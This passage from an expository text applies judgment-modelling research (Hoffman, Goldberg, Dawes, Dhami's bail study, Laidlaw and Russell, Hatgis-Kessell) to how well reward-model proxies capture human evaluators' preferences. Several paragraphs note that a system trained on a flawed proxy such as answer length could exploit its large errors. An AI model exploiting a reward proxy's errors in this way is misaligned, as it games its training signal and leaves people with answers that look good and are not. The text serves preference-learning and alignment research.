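If repeats show that part of the residual is consistent, the next step is to plot the residual against cues outside the model, including the time of day and the position in the sequence. In the earlier variant of the running example, the evaluator also valued clarity, and leaving clarity out gave length a false weight of 0.21. If clarity were recorded, the residual would correlate with it at about 0.37, and adding it to the model would bring the weight on length back to zero. Cues already in a linear regression never correlate with its residual, but a curve in the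 plot of the residual against them can still show that the model has the wrong form, as with the evaluator who rewards only answers that are both correct and clear.

Next, the researcher should fit a model to each evaluator separately and check whether the weights differ by more than chance would explain. Most evaluators contribute too few judgments for this, so some methods share information between them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses low-rank reward modelling, which learns a small set of basic reward functions from all the evaluators' comparisons and gives each evaluator her own weights on them. If the basic functions represented accuracy and brevity, one evaluator might have weights of 1 and 0.2 and another 0.3 and 1. If evaluators never make mistakes, separate fits can reveal how many of them prefer each answer but not how strongly they prefer it.

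The last check is calibration, in which the researcher groups new comparisons by the probability that the model gave to the favourite and counts how often the favourite won. If it won only 90 per cent of the comparisons where the model predicted 98 per cent, the evaluator may have occasional lapses that the logistic formula doesn't allow for. Good overall calibration can hide errors that cancel out, so the researcher should repeat the check for each evaluator and each type of case. The pooled model of A and B correctly predicts that A will win 60 per cent of the time, but each individual evaluator always chooses A or always chooses B. Even these finer checks are averages, so they would barely change if the model made a few very large errors of the kind that a system trained on the proxy might exploit.

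## What predictive accuracy says about the rule

Hoffman concluded from his two formulas, $X+Y$ and $\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+2XY}$, that even perfect prediction would not show that a researcher had discovered the judge's mental process. Choosing between such formulas would require a criterion other than accuracy.

This did not trouble him, because he defined a mental process as a functional relationship between the information a judge receives and the judgments she makes, or "a set of intervening variables, nothing more". He had also considered defining it as private experience or as physical events in the nervous system. But nobody else can observe private experience, and although the physical events were observable in principle, the techniques available in 1960 had explained little about thinking. By his definition, a formula that predicts the judgments well has described the process, although simplicity,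 generality and testable consequences also count.

The definition covers only the cases where the relationship holds. If Hoffman's cues are test scores that start at zero, his formulas always agree. But if the cues are deviations from the average, a patient with values of −1 and −2 gets −3 from the addition formula and 3 from the square-root formula. A researcher who had seen only above-average patients would find that both formulas describe the judge perfectly, even though they give this patient opposite scores.

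Dawes took *paramorphic* to mean that a weighted average can simulate judges even though they don't compute one. Hoffman had left open whether they do, and wrote only that nobody knew how completely or accurately the formula represented the underlying process. Goldberg thought regression models were probably somewhat inappropriate for explaining how clinicians combine cues, but saw little controversy about how well the models predict.

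Goldberg also describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which a weighted sum did well although the experimenters had built the correct answers from a rule in which the effect of one cue depended on the others. People learned to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour, with feedback on the right answers. By the end of training, one participant's answers correlated at 0.84 with the correct ones, while a linear model of that participant's answers correlated at 0.89. Someone who looked only at accuracy could have concluded that the rule was additive.

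### What a weighted sum captures

Brehmer (1994), in *The Psychology of Linear Judgment Models*, argues that linear models fit judgments well because they capture how judges let one cue stand in for another. Following Einhorn and colleagues, he calls this *vicarious functioning*, a term from Brunswik's psychology. Cues in natural situations are usually interrelated, which makes them partly interchangeable (Adelman, Dhami and Kaufmann, 2025, *Vicarious Mediation and Vicarious Functioning*). For example, a doctor who has no blood test might go by the patient's colour and temperature. A weighted sum also lets cues substitute for each other, since a high value on one can make up for a low value on another. On this view, the model captures the judge's trade-offs even if she does not compute a weighted sum.

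Brehmer points out that when cues can replace one another, many combinations of weights lead to the same achievement, so wide differences between judges' weights are unsurprising. He advises psychologists to look for stable patterns in achievement and in whatever affects it, rather than in the use of particular cues. This is good advice for someone who wants general laws of judgment, but it helps a developer less, because a system trained on the proxy may produce cases in which the cues no longer correlate.

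A close fit doesn't settle how the judge makes her trade-offs either. Early researchers inferred an additive rule from what seemed to be large correlations between a regression model and people's predictions. Birnbaum (1976) found data consistent with an averaging rule, in which the weights depend on how valid the cues are. With two cues, such a rule has the form

$$\frac{w_1s_1+w_2s_2}{w_1+w_2},$$

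where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the values the person assigns to the cues and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their weights. If every case includes both cues and the weights stay the same, the denominator is constant and the formula is just a weighted sum on a different scale. No accuracy score could then separate averaging from adding.

Adding and averaging differ when a cue is missing. Suppose a job applicant has one reference worth 9 points and then sends an equally weighted one worth 7. An evaluator who adds raises the score from 9 to 16, but one who averages lowers it to 8. An additive proxy could therefore predict the averaging evaluator perfectly on complete files but get the direction of the score change wrong when a reference is missing.

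### Accuracy in the running example

For comparisons, accuracy usually means the share of pairs in which the proxy gives the higher score to the answer that the evaluator preferred. Suppose the evaluator in the running example rates each answer once and prefers the one with the higher rating. If scores and ratings are normally distributed and correlate at $r$, the proxy agrees with her on a share of pairs equal to

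$$1-\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}.$$

The proxy and the evaluator can be drawn as two arrows from the centre of a circle, where the cosine of the angle between them is their correlation, $r$. Each pair of answers is a point in a random direction from the centre. The proxy and the evaluator disagree about a pair if its point lies ahead of one arrow and behind the other, which happens with a probability equal to the angle divided by 180 degrees. A correlation of 0.9 gives an angle of 25.8 degrees, so they disagree on 14.4 per cent of pairs and the proxy's accuracy is 85.6 per cent. With no correlation, the angle is 90 degrees and the accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

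The table applies the formula to the three proxies. The last two columns show what would happen if the evaluator rated each answer five times and the researcher used the average, or if her ratings contained no noise.

| Proxy | One rating | Average of five | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 85.6% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Equal weights | 84.1% | 90.2% | 92.8% |
| Length only | 80.1% | 84.2% | 85.6% |

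With single ratings, the length-only proxy is only five and a half points less accurate than the correct one, although it uses nothing that the evaluator uses. Noise in her ratings narrows the gap, and averaging five ratings widens it to nine points. But even if she never made a mistake, she would agree with the length-only proxy on 85.6 per cent of pairs.

The evaluator's ratings on two occasions correlate at 0.81, which is also the correlation between her ratings and the length-only proxy. She would therefore agree with her own earlier preferences on 80.1 per cent of pairs, the same rate as the proxy. A second evaluator who used the same rule with the same amount of independent noise would also agree with her on 80.1 per cent. A developer could then truthfully report that the length-only proxy agrees with people as often as people agree with one another.

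The equal-weight proxy is even harder to tell from the correct one, because the two order only about 7 per cent of pairs differently, or about 72 in a test of 1,000 independent pairs. On average, the correct proxy would agree with the evaluator on 44 of those 72 pairs and the equal-weight proxy on 28, a difference just short of statistically significant by the usual standards.

Researchers normally measure accuracy on a *held-out set* of judgments they did not use to fit the model. This protects against overfitting, in which a model matches accidents of the sample that won't recur, but not against a correlation that also appears in the held-out set. If the held-out answers come from the same source, length still correlates with correctness at 0.9 and the length-only proxy still scores 80.1 per cent. Testing on a million new pairs would only make the estimate of that figure more precise.

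The held-out set contains evidence against the proxy. Length and correctness order about 14 per cent of pairs differently, and on those pairs the length-only proxy agrees with the evaluator only 31 per cent of the time. The overall score hides these failures because length and correctness give the same order on the other 86 per cent of pairs. In a set of answers where length and correctness were unrelated, the proxy's accuracy would fall to 50 per cent.

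### A simple rule for bail decisions

When an English court adjourns a case, magistrates decide whether the defendant goes free until the next hearing, goes free on conditions or stays in custody. *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001) compared how well three models predicted these decisions. Two of them add up all the cues, one with different weights and the other with equal weights. The third, the *matching heuristic*, considers cues one at a time and bases its prediction on a single one.

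Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, explain how researchers construct the heuristic. Each cue has two values, and the researcher marks as critical the value that more often went with a punitive decision. The researcher then ranks the cues by the share of cases with the critical value that ended punitively. For a new case, the heuristic checks the first $k$ cues in that order. It predicts a punitive decision as soon as it finds a critical value, and a lenient one if it finds none. The researcher tries every possible $k$ and keeps the one that best predicts decisions in the cases used for fitting.

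In Dhami's first study, magistrates decided hypothetical cases described by nine cues. She fitted models to their decisions and also tested the models on cases she had not used to fit them. For the second study, two observers sat in on bail hearings in two London courts between November 1997 and February 1998, usually two or three mornings a week. They recorded up to 25 facts about each case from what people said and from the written papers. The magistrates who sit together change constantly, so Dhami modelled each court's decisions as a whole.

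The matching heuristic described and predicted the decisions better than either weighted sum. According to this model, the magistrates searched little of the available information and based each decision on one cue. Some used cues named in the law on bail, while others used facts about the defendant or about crime control. The magistrates did not report these extra-legal cues as influential. All of them were highly confident in their decisions, though most were somewhat inconsistent.

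These results support the claim that a few cues are enough to predict a magistrate's decisions. The first study also gives good evidence about which of the nine cues mattered, because Dhami had removed the correlations between them, so a cue couldn't predict decisions merely because it was correlated with another. The real hearings give weaker evidence about which cues mattered. The recorded cues had few correlations with one another, but any of them might have predicted decisions only because it was correlated with something the observers didn't record.

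The evidence is weaker on how magistrates reach their decisions. The matching heuristic predicts a punitive decision whenever at least one of its $k$ cues has the critical value, whatever order the cues are in. A weighted sum can make the same predictions by counting only the critical values among those $k$ cues and predicting a punitive decision if the count is at least 1. For example, one magistrate might first check for previous convictions and, if there are none, for a fixed address. Another might always check both and refuse unconditional bail if either is unfavourable. They would make the same decision in every case. The heuristic's success therefore counts against the particular weighted sums that Dhami tested, but it can't show that magistrates search in order and stop early. A researcher would need other evidence for that, such as a record of what magistrates read before deciding.

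The comparison may also have favored the matching heuristic. Leiser and Schatzberg report Bröder's criticism that the heuristic had one more free parameter than the models it was compared with, which gave it more room to fit the data. They cite Roberts and Pashler, who hold that models compared in this way should be of similar complexity.

Leiser and Schatzberg studied 639 files from two traffic judges in a large Israeli town. They recorded eleven cues, including the seriousness of the offence, previous offences and whether the defendant appeared in court. They measured severity by weighting fines, licence suspensions and prison terms equally, then split the sentences at the median into punitive and non-punitive. They chose the best number of cues for each type of model and tested it on cases that hadn't been used to fit it. The weighted sum predicted slightly better than the matching heuristic,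 which used only a fraction of the cues, so the study did not reproduce Dhami's result. Sentencing traffic offenders is a different task from granting bail, so both findings could be right. The researchers also wanted to compare the models with the judges' own accounts, but both judges declined to discuss how they decided.

One of their examples shows that the more accurate of two rules can be wrong about the direction of a cue. Suppose 300 of 400 men and 90 of 100 women receive a severe punishment. Women are more likely to be punished severely, at 90 per cent against 75, but more men than women are punished severely, so a researcher could mark either sex as critical. A rule that predicts severity for men and leniency for women is right in 310 of the 500 cases, or 62 per cent. The reverse rule is right in 190, or 38 per cent, because it predicts leniency for all the men, who are most of the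 defendants. A rule that always predicts severity is right in 78 per cent.

### Models that outperform the judge

The best argument for caring only about prediction is that models of judges are often more accurate than the judges themselves. Goldberg found that 25 of his 29 models of clinical psychologists predicted the diagnosis better than the psychologist did (Dawes reported 26). The average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.31, but the gain was not just overfitting. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate than the psychologist in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

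Dawes describes similar results for graduate students at the University of Illinois, who predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures of background, ability and personality. Each judge was outperformed by a linear model of that judge. The only published exception he knew of was a study by Libby, who asked 43 loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly, and the models of them classified 72 per cent correctly.

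Libby had found that 77 per cent of the officers did better than their models. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very skewed distributions, so he transformed them and fitted the models again, using the same firms and judgments. This time, 72 per cent of the models did better than their officers. Whether "the model of the judge" beats the judge can therefore depend on how the researcher scales the cues.

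The lens model equation explains where the advantage comes from. A linear model of the judge has a correlation of $GR_e$ with the outcome. Subtracting the judge's own achievement gives Goldberg's formula for the model's advantage:

$$\Delta = GR_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

The first term is the model's gain from removing the judge's departures from her own linear rule. The second is its loss because some of those departures were valid. For the typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and $C$ 0.08, which gives a gain of about 0.07 and a loss of about 0.05. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, most of the individual noise cancelled out and $R_s$ rose to 0.89. Removing the remaining departures therefore gained less, and a model of this average had a correlation of 0.33 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.35 for the average itself.

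These are good reasons to use a model if the goal is accurate diagnosis, but they don't justify crediting the judge's particular weights, since Dawes found that random weights with the right signs also beat real judges. They also give no reason to think that the model represents what the judge cares about. If $C$ is zero, the model's advantage over the judge is $GR_e(1-R_s)$, which grows as the model fits the judge less well. Suppose $G$ is 0.8 and $R_e$ is 0.7, so that the model correlates with the outcome at 0.56. A judge with an $R_s$ of 0.9 achieves 0.50 and one with an $R_s$ of 0.6 achieves 0.34, so the model has a larger advantage over the judge it fits less well.

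A model may miss part of a judge's ratings because the judge was careless, or because the judge values something unrelated to the outcome. Suppose an admissions committee rates applicants by academic record and hardship overcome, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on two uncorrelated, standardised cues. Later grades correlate at 0.5 with academic record and not at all with hardship. The committee's ratings then correlate at $0.8\times0.5=0.4$ with grades, while the predictions of a model that ignores hardship correlate at 0.5. The model predicts grades better than the committee does because it leaves out one of the committee's two criteria, and a perfectly faithful model would predict them less well.

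A proxy with the wrong rule can even judge correctness better than the evaluator does. In the running example, a single rating from the evaluator correlates with correctness at 0.90, the equal-weight proxy at 0.97, and the length-only proxy at 0.90. These results depend on the correlation between length and correctness in the answers collected. The equal-weight proxy replaces the evaluator's noise with an error that varies with length, which is smaller than the noise in these answers but far easier to exploit.

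A model repeats any misconception that its judges share, as the model of the corn experts did. Cronbach and Gleser warn of this in a passage that Goldberg quotes.

Goldberg intended his method for situations in which nobody can observe the outcome. He argued that if models predict better than judges where the outcome is known, it is reasonable to expect the same where it isn't. This is plausible for diagnosis, because the patient's condition doesn't depend on the psychologist's opinion. It is less convincing when the aim is to learn what people want from an AI system's answers. Their preferences are then the target, and when someone's judgment differs from the model's prediction, no later event shows whether that person made a mistake or used a criterion the model lacks.

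### Accuracy benchmarks for reward models

Developers compare reward models on benchmarks of questions with answers already labelled as better or worse. The reward model scores each answer separately. In the simplest format, each question has two answers, and the benchmark score is the share of questions on which the better answer gets the higher score. A reward model that scored at random would get 50 per cent.

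RewardBench 2, a public benchmark released in 2025, mostly uses a harder format, with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so a random scorer gets 25 per cent. Its results in this format aren't directly comparable with accuracy on pairs. Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer above any given incorrect one 90 per cent of the time. It gets 90 per cent of the questions right if its errors all fall on the same questions, but only 70 per cent if they all fall on different ones.

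The highest achievable score depends on where the labels come from. If somebody has checked the answers against known facts, it can be close to 100 per cent. If each label is one person's judgment, some labels are accidents that no model could predict. In the running example, two evaluators who share the rule agree on 80.1 per cent of pairs, but the best possible proxy scores 85.6 per cent, because comparing it with an evaluator involves one noisy judgment rather than two. A reward model's accuracy can therefore exceed the rate of human agreement. If the scores are not assumed to be normal, the ceiling could be anywhere between 80.1 and 88.8 per cent for the same rate of agreement. A score of 95 per cent on supposedly new labels of this kind would most likely mean that the reward model had seen the labels in training or that the estimate of agreement was wrong.

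Real disagreement between evaluators also limits predictive accuracy. If 60 per cent of them always prefer A to B and the rest always prefer B, a reward model that gives each answer a single score can predict at most 60 per cent of their choices correctly. A model that also took the evaluator's identity as input could predict them all.

Benchmark designers can raise the ceiling on accuracy by keeping only pairs on which several judgments agree, but this also raises the accuracy of bad proxies. If they keep only the pairs that the evaluator in the running example ordered the same way twice, the accuracy of the correct proxy rises from 85.6 to 94.5 per cent, and that of the length-only proxy from 80.1 to 87.5 per cent. The remaining pairs have larger differences in correctness, and length usually orders such pairs the same way as correctness does.

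High benchmark accuracy shows that a reward model matches the choices of the people who labelled the benchmark, who may not share the rule of the evaluator the developer wants to model. Accuracy also depends only on which answer the model scores higher. If the model wrongly scores a long answer higher, its accuracy falls by the same amount whether the gap is 0.1 points or 100, although a system trained to raise the score would have far more to gain from the larger error.

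## Choosing new cases that separate competing rules

A judgment counts against a proxy only if the proxy predicted a different one. In the answers collected for the running example, length and correctness rank most pairs the same way, so most of the evaluator's choices are consistent with both the wrong proxies and the right one. More judgments of the same kind would add evidence very slowly. Asking the evaluator about pairs on which the remaining proxies disagree is more useful. These pairs are easy to find because a computer can score a million pairs with every proxy before the evaluator sees one.

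### Breaking the link between length and correctness

Suppose writers produce long and short versions of both correct and incorrect answers, so that length and correctness no longer correlate. The evaluator still judges by correctness, with the same noise, so the correctness-only proxy agrees with her on 85.6 per cent of pairs, as before. The equal-weight proxy now has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, with correctness and $0.9\times0.71=0.64$ with her ratings. Its accuracy drops to 72.0 per cent, by the arccosine formula from the previous section, and the length-only proxy's accuracy drops to 50 per cent.

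The larger gap makes it much easier to tell the first two proxies apart. On a pair that they order differently, exactly one of them agrees with the evaluator, and the other pairs don't affect the comparison. The test is therefore like checking whether a coin is fair. If she sides with the correctness-only proxy on a share $p$ of these disagreements, the number of disagreements needed is about

$$m=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2.$$

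The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the power, or the chance of detecting the difference, at 80 per cent. With independent cues, the angle between the two proxies is 45 degrees, so they disagree on 25 per cent of pairs. The gap in accuracy is 13.7 percentage points and must equal $0.25(2p-1)$, so $p$ is 0.774.

| | Cues correlate at 0.9 | Cues independent |
|---|---|---|
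| Pairs that the two proxies order differently | 7.2% | 25% |
| Share of these on which she sides with correctness only | 61.0% | 77.4% |
| Disagreements needed | 159 | 24 |
| Pairs needed | about 2,200 | about 100 |

The last row divides the number of disagreements by how often they occur, with a small allowance for chance variation in that number.

Even without new answers, the researcher could avoid most of the 2,200 judgments by showing the evaluator only pairs on which the proxies disagree, since about 159 of these are enough. But most of these disagreements are slight, and noise in her judgments often determines which answer she prefers. Constructed pairs can be much clearer. If one answer is one standard deviation more correct but one and a half standard deviations shorter, the equal-weight proxy favours the longer answer, while the evaluator prefers the more correct one 93 per cent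 of the time. Fewer than one in 100,000 of the original pairs would differ that much in both respects.

### Which question to ask next

With more than two rivals, the researcher can work in rounds:

1. List the proxies that still fit, including alternatives with quite different weights.
2. Compute what each predicts for a large pool of candidate pairs.
3. Collect judgments on the pairs where the predictions differ most.
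4. Refit the proxies, drop those that now fit clearly worse, and look for new rivals.
5. Repeat until the remaining proxies agree on every case that matters for the intended use.

The third step needs a measure of disagreement that allows for the evaluator's noise. A common choice is *expected information gain*, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the rule. Let $\pi_k$ be the current probability that rule $k$ is the right one, and $p_k(q)$ the probability it assigns to the evaluator choosing the first answer in pair $q$. The gain is

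$$I(q)=h\Big(\sum_k\pi_k\,p_k(q)\Big)-\sum_k\pi_k\,h\big(p_k(q)\big),$$

where $h(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures in bits how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. The first term is the total uncertainty about her answer. The second is the part that would remain if the researcher knew the rule, so the difference is what the answer can reveal about the rule.

Suppose two rules are equally probable:

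| Pair | Rule 1 predicts | Rule 2 predicts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| C | 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| D | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

On its own, uncertainty about her choice is a poor guide to which pair to show her. Her choice in pair B is equally unpredictable under both rules, so seeing it would not help tell them apart. Pair D has about 18 times the expected gain of pair C. If she chooses the first answer in pair D, the probability of rule 1 rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and the same choice in a similar pair raises it to about 99 per cent.

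The calculation considers only the rules on the list. If the evaluator uses none of them, one may still end up with most of the probability, and every new question will test distinctions that don't matter to her. Including some randomly chosen pairs in each round guards against this, because a large, consistent residual on them would show that the list is incomplete. The random pairs are also needed to estimate accuracy, because the selected pairs would misrepresent it. Selecting pairs this way can also shift a Bradley–Terry fit if the model's assumptions fail.

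### Adaptive questions and near-even choices

Choosing each question based on earlier answers can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) proves how large the reduction is for an evaluator who never makes mistakes. The goal is a reward function that agrees with her on every possible pair of trajectories, which requires at least a full ranking of the options (combinations of a situation and an action) at every step. A researcher who fixes the questions in advance must include every pair of options, because any two might be neighbours in the evaluator's ranking, and only a direct comparison reveals the order of neighbours. With 25 options, that means 300 comparisons per step. A researcher who adapts the questions can sort the options instead. Guaranteeing a full ranking of 25 options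 by sorting takes at least 84 comparisons, and good methods come close to that number.

Drago and colleagues prove that if a necessary comparison is skipped, the error in the reward can in the worst case be as large as the reward can be, because noiseless choices show which of two options is preferred but not by how much.

If an evaluator follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the most efficient comparisons are between options she values almost equally. The researcher infers the difference in score from the log-odds of her choices. An error of one percentage point in the estimated probability changes the inferred difference by 0.04 when the probability is near 50 per cent, but by about 0.5 when it is near 98. Estimates near 98 per cent vary less from sample to sample, which partly offsets this, but reaching the same precision there still takes about 13 times as many comparisons.

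This is compatible with the advice to look for strong disagreement between rules, because the two kinds of pair serve different aims. When rules make opposite, confident predictions about a pair, the evaluator's choice can eliminate one of them. Pairs that leave her torn are useful for measuring trade-offs. If she can't decide between a more correct answer and a clearer one, the researcher learns how much clarity makes up for how much correctness. Drago and colleagues see their result as a potential drawback of the Bradley–Terry model, and there is good reason for caution, since an evaluator with no real preference may go by habit or by which answer comes first. Such influences matter most in near-even pairs.

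Their algorithm for finding the best comparisons is not yet practical with people. In each round, the evaluator answers every candidate question once, and the algorithm drops those that almost certainly don't belong to the best set. In simulations with nine options per step, the search took an average of about 340 to 191,000 rounds, depending on how good the set had to be and how large the rewards could be. Each round can contain 36 questions for each step. The method also assumes that the researcher can construct any trajectory.

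### Natural and constructed cases

Egon Brunswik, who developed the lens model, would have objected to the writers' artificial answers. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes his method of *representative design*, in which researchers ideally draw cases at random from the population to which they want to generalise. Hammond, who was Brunswik's student, argued that psychologists sample people in order to generalise to other people, and should sample situations for the same reason.

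The objection applies to the running example. An evaluator who can't check every claim might treat length as a sign of thoroughness. After several long answers that turn out to be wrong, she might stop trusting length. The researcher would then conclude that she ignores it, although she relies on it in her normal work. Strange combinations of features might also make her suspect a test and read more carefully than usual.

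Some evidence suggests that people's rules survive such changes. In the small 1982 experiment on the importance of cues, people's raw weights didn't change significantly when the correlations between the cues did. Dhami's matching heuristic also did better than weighted sums in hypothetical bail cases and real hearings. Neither study involved anything like a long, fluent and wrong answer from an AI system, so a developer still has to check whether an evaluator's rule holds for such answers.

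As a compromise, Hammond proposed that researchers may construct cases if these have the same formal properties as natural ones, including the number of cues, their distributions, their correlations with one another and how well they predict the outcome. In one study he and his colleagues asked 21 highway engineers to judge the safety of 40 highways from 10 cues, such as lane width. They took eight of the cues from highway department records and measured the other two from videotapes, then presented them all as filmstrips, bar graphs or formulas. Matching the properties of natural cases keeps the constructed ones realistic, but it doesn't help to separate rival rules, because it preserves the correlations that make the rules hard to tell apart.

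Representative design is also hard to carry out, because someone has to decide which population of cases to represent and which of the many possible combinations to include. Dhami and Mumpower cite a 2004 review that found that few studies of judgment used it. Hammond admitted that he had not always used it, for fear of becoming "isolated and ostracized".

A sensible design uses both natural and edited answers. A random sample of natural answers shows how well each proxy predicts ordinary judgments. The researcher then makes minimal edits to some natural answers, such as trimming a correct one or padding a wrong one with relevant background, and discards any edited answer that no real system would write. The evaluator sees both kinds in random order without being told which is which, and the researcher fits the weights to each kind separately.

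The natural sample has to be larger than the constructed one because length varies little independently of correctness in natural answers. If the evaluator rates 100 natural answers, the standard error of the weight on length is 0.10, compared with 0.044 for 100 constructed answers. Ratings of 500 natural and 100 constructed answers would therefore estimate the weight about equally well, and a researcher comparing the two estimates would detect a difference of 0.17 about 80 per cent of the time. If the weights match, the researcher can pool the data. If they don't, the evaluator judges the two kinds of answer differently, and the right weights depend on which kind the proxy will be used to score.

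### Decisions under uncertainty

Some cases are informative because the evaluator herself can't be sure of the right answer. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study people who make yes-or-no decisions. One example is a doctor in an emergency room who decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. She can make two mistakes. Treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack costs $c$, and failing to treat one who is costs $1-c$. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$ given what she knows, treatment has an expected cost of $(1-q)c$ and no treatment has an expected cost of $q(1-c)$. She should therefore treat when

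$$(1-q)\,c\le q\,(1-c),\quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad q\ge c.$$

The probability at which she starts to treat shows how she trades off the two mistakes. If she treats patients with a 12 per cent risk but not those with an 8 per cent risk, $c$ lies between 0.08 and 0.12, which means she considers a missed heart attack about 7 to 12 times as bad as needless treatment.

If every test were conclusive, doctors with any value of $c$ would treat everyone who was having a heart attack and nobody else. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover the trade-off from such decisions, however many there are. Under uncertainty, the researcher can estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, from

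$$m\ge\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. The formula ensures that at least one case probably falls just below the threshold and one just above it. If the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $p_c$ is 1, and 185 decisions are enough to find $c$ to within 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, the number rises to about 1,850.

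A researcher who can choose the cases needs far fewer of them. The first hypothetical patient has a risk of 50 per cent, the next 25 or 75 per cent depending on the doctor's answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range in which the threshold could lie, so five answers from a consistent doctor locate it to within 2 percentage points. However, Laidlaw and Russell prefer to observe real decisions, because people may find abstract comparisons hard to evaluate and may give biased answers.

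The method also works for some doctors who decide imperfectly. If the doctor uses only blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best possible decisions with them, the researcher can compute the risk from the same two facts and look for the threshold as before. If the researcher doesn't know which facts she uses, the researcher needs a further technical assumption and many more decisions. The required number grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$, so halving the error takes four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

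The main weakness is that the researcher has to know the true risks and assume that the doctor does too. Suppose the doctor overestimates every risk by a factor of two and treats when she believes the risk is at least 20 per cent. She is then treating when the true risk is at least 10 per cent, so the researcher will infer that she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as needless treatment, when she considers it four times as bad. The analysis also assumes that she minimises expected cost, which people don't always do.

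### Other environments and other questions

Decisions in a second environment can settle what no number of decisions in the first would. In an earlier example, an action led to one of two situations with equal probability, and rewards of 11 and −9 for those situations were indistinguishable from rewards of 1 and 1. Suppose the researcher also observes the evaluator where the probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent, and her decisions show that the action is again worth 1. The two unknown rewards, $a$ and $b$, must then satisfy

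$$0.5a+0.5b=1\quad\text{and}\quad0.6a+0.4b=1,$$

and the only solution is $a=b=1$. If three situations could follow the action, the researcher would need a third environment.

A new environment has to differ in the right respect to separate competing rules. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) proves this for a model of how people use cues when they estimate probabilities. A choice between two cues reveals how much weight people give to the cues' frequencies only if one cue is more common than the other. When the cues were equally common, two different sets of parameters gave the same predictions, and varying the frequencies separated them.

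Asking a different question about the same cases can help in a similar way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, uses a lottery as an example. People reveal that winning is better than losing when they compare outcomes by total reward, and that buying the ticket was a mistake when they compare decisions by regret. A researcher who collected both kinds of preference would learn more than from either alone, though the paper leaves testing this idea to future work.

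### Changing what evaluators see, learn and answer

Researchers usually choose a preference model to match how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the reverse and changed the conditions so that people would judge in the way the model assumes. They taught people recruited online the rules and rewards of a delivery game like the one in the earlier study of regret, then asked them to choose between pairs of short paths. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to groups that they steered towards summed reward or regret. They did this in three ways:

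- **Display.** The screen showed each path's summed reward or its regret. This is possible only when the researcher already knows the true reward.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised choosing by it and received feedback. Some then made their choices in the same game, and others in a new game with different rewards.
- **Question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

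The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended model, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

| Intervention | People per group | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
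| Question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Display and training had large effects, except for regret training in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret after learning two games tired people out. Changing the question moved choices about ten points towards summed reward but had no clear effect on regret. In a version of the game with random outcomes, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved choices towards its intended model, and one moved them towards the other model.

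These figures are less certain than they look. The significance tests treat each choice as a separate data point, though most groups had only nine or ten people. The researchers also excluded many participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, including 33 of 60 in the question experiment. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The trained groups also answered a differently worded question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of the wording.

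A closer match didn't always lead to a better reward function. Training people to use summed reward in the same game raised the match by 22 points, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of summed reward as a preference model. Even when evaluators follow a model perfectly, their choices can't supply information that the model leaves out.

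A more basic worry is that the intervention may change the preferences it is supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward. They knew the reward in their experiments because they had taught it to every participant. A developer normally doesn't know it, and a closer fit could also mean the evaluators have adopted the developer's criterion. In the extreme case, if a developer told the evaluators always to choose the longer answer, the length-only proxy would predict every choice.

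The participants' opinions suggest that this worry is realistic. After the first training experiment, they rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for summed reward, so many people in the summed reward group must have made choices they didn't think were right.

An ordinary question can also influence people's judgments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their judgments because they knew an AI system would learn from them. A developer who trains evaluators should therefore keep an untrained group for comparison, ask the trained evaluators where they disagree with the rule, and test whether the resulting proxy also predicts the choices of people who never learned the rule.

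## What happens when a system is optimised against the proxy

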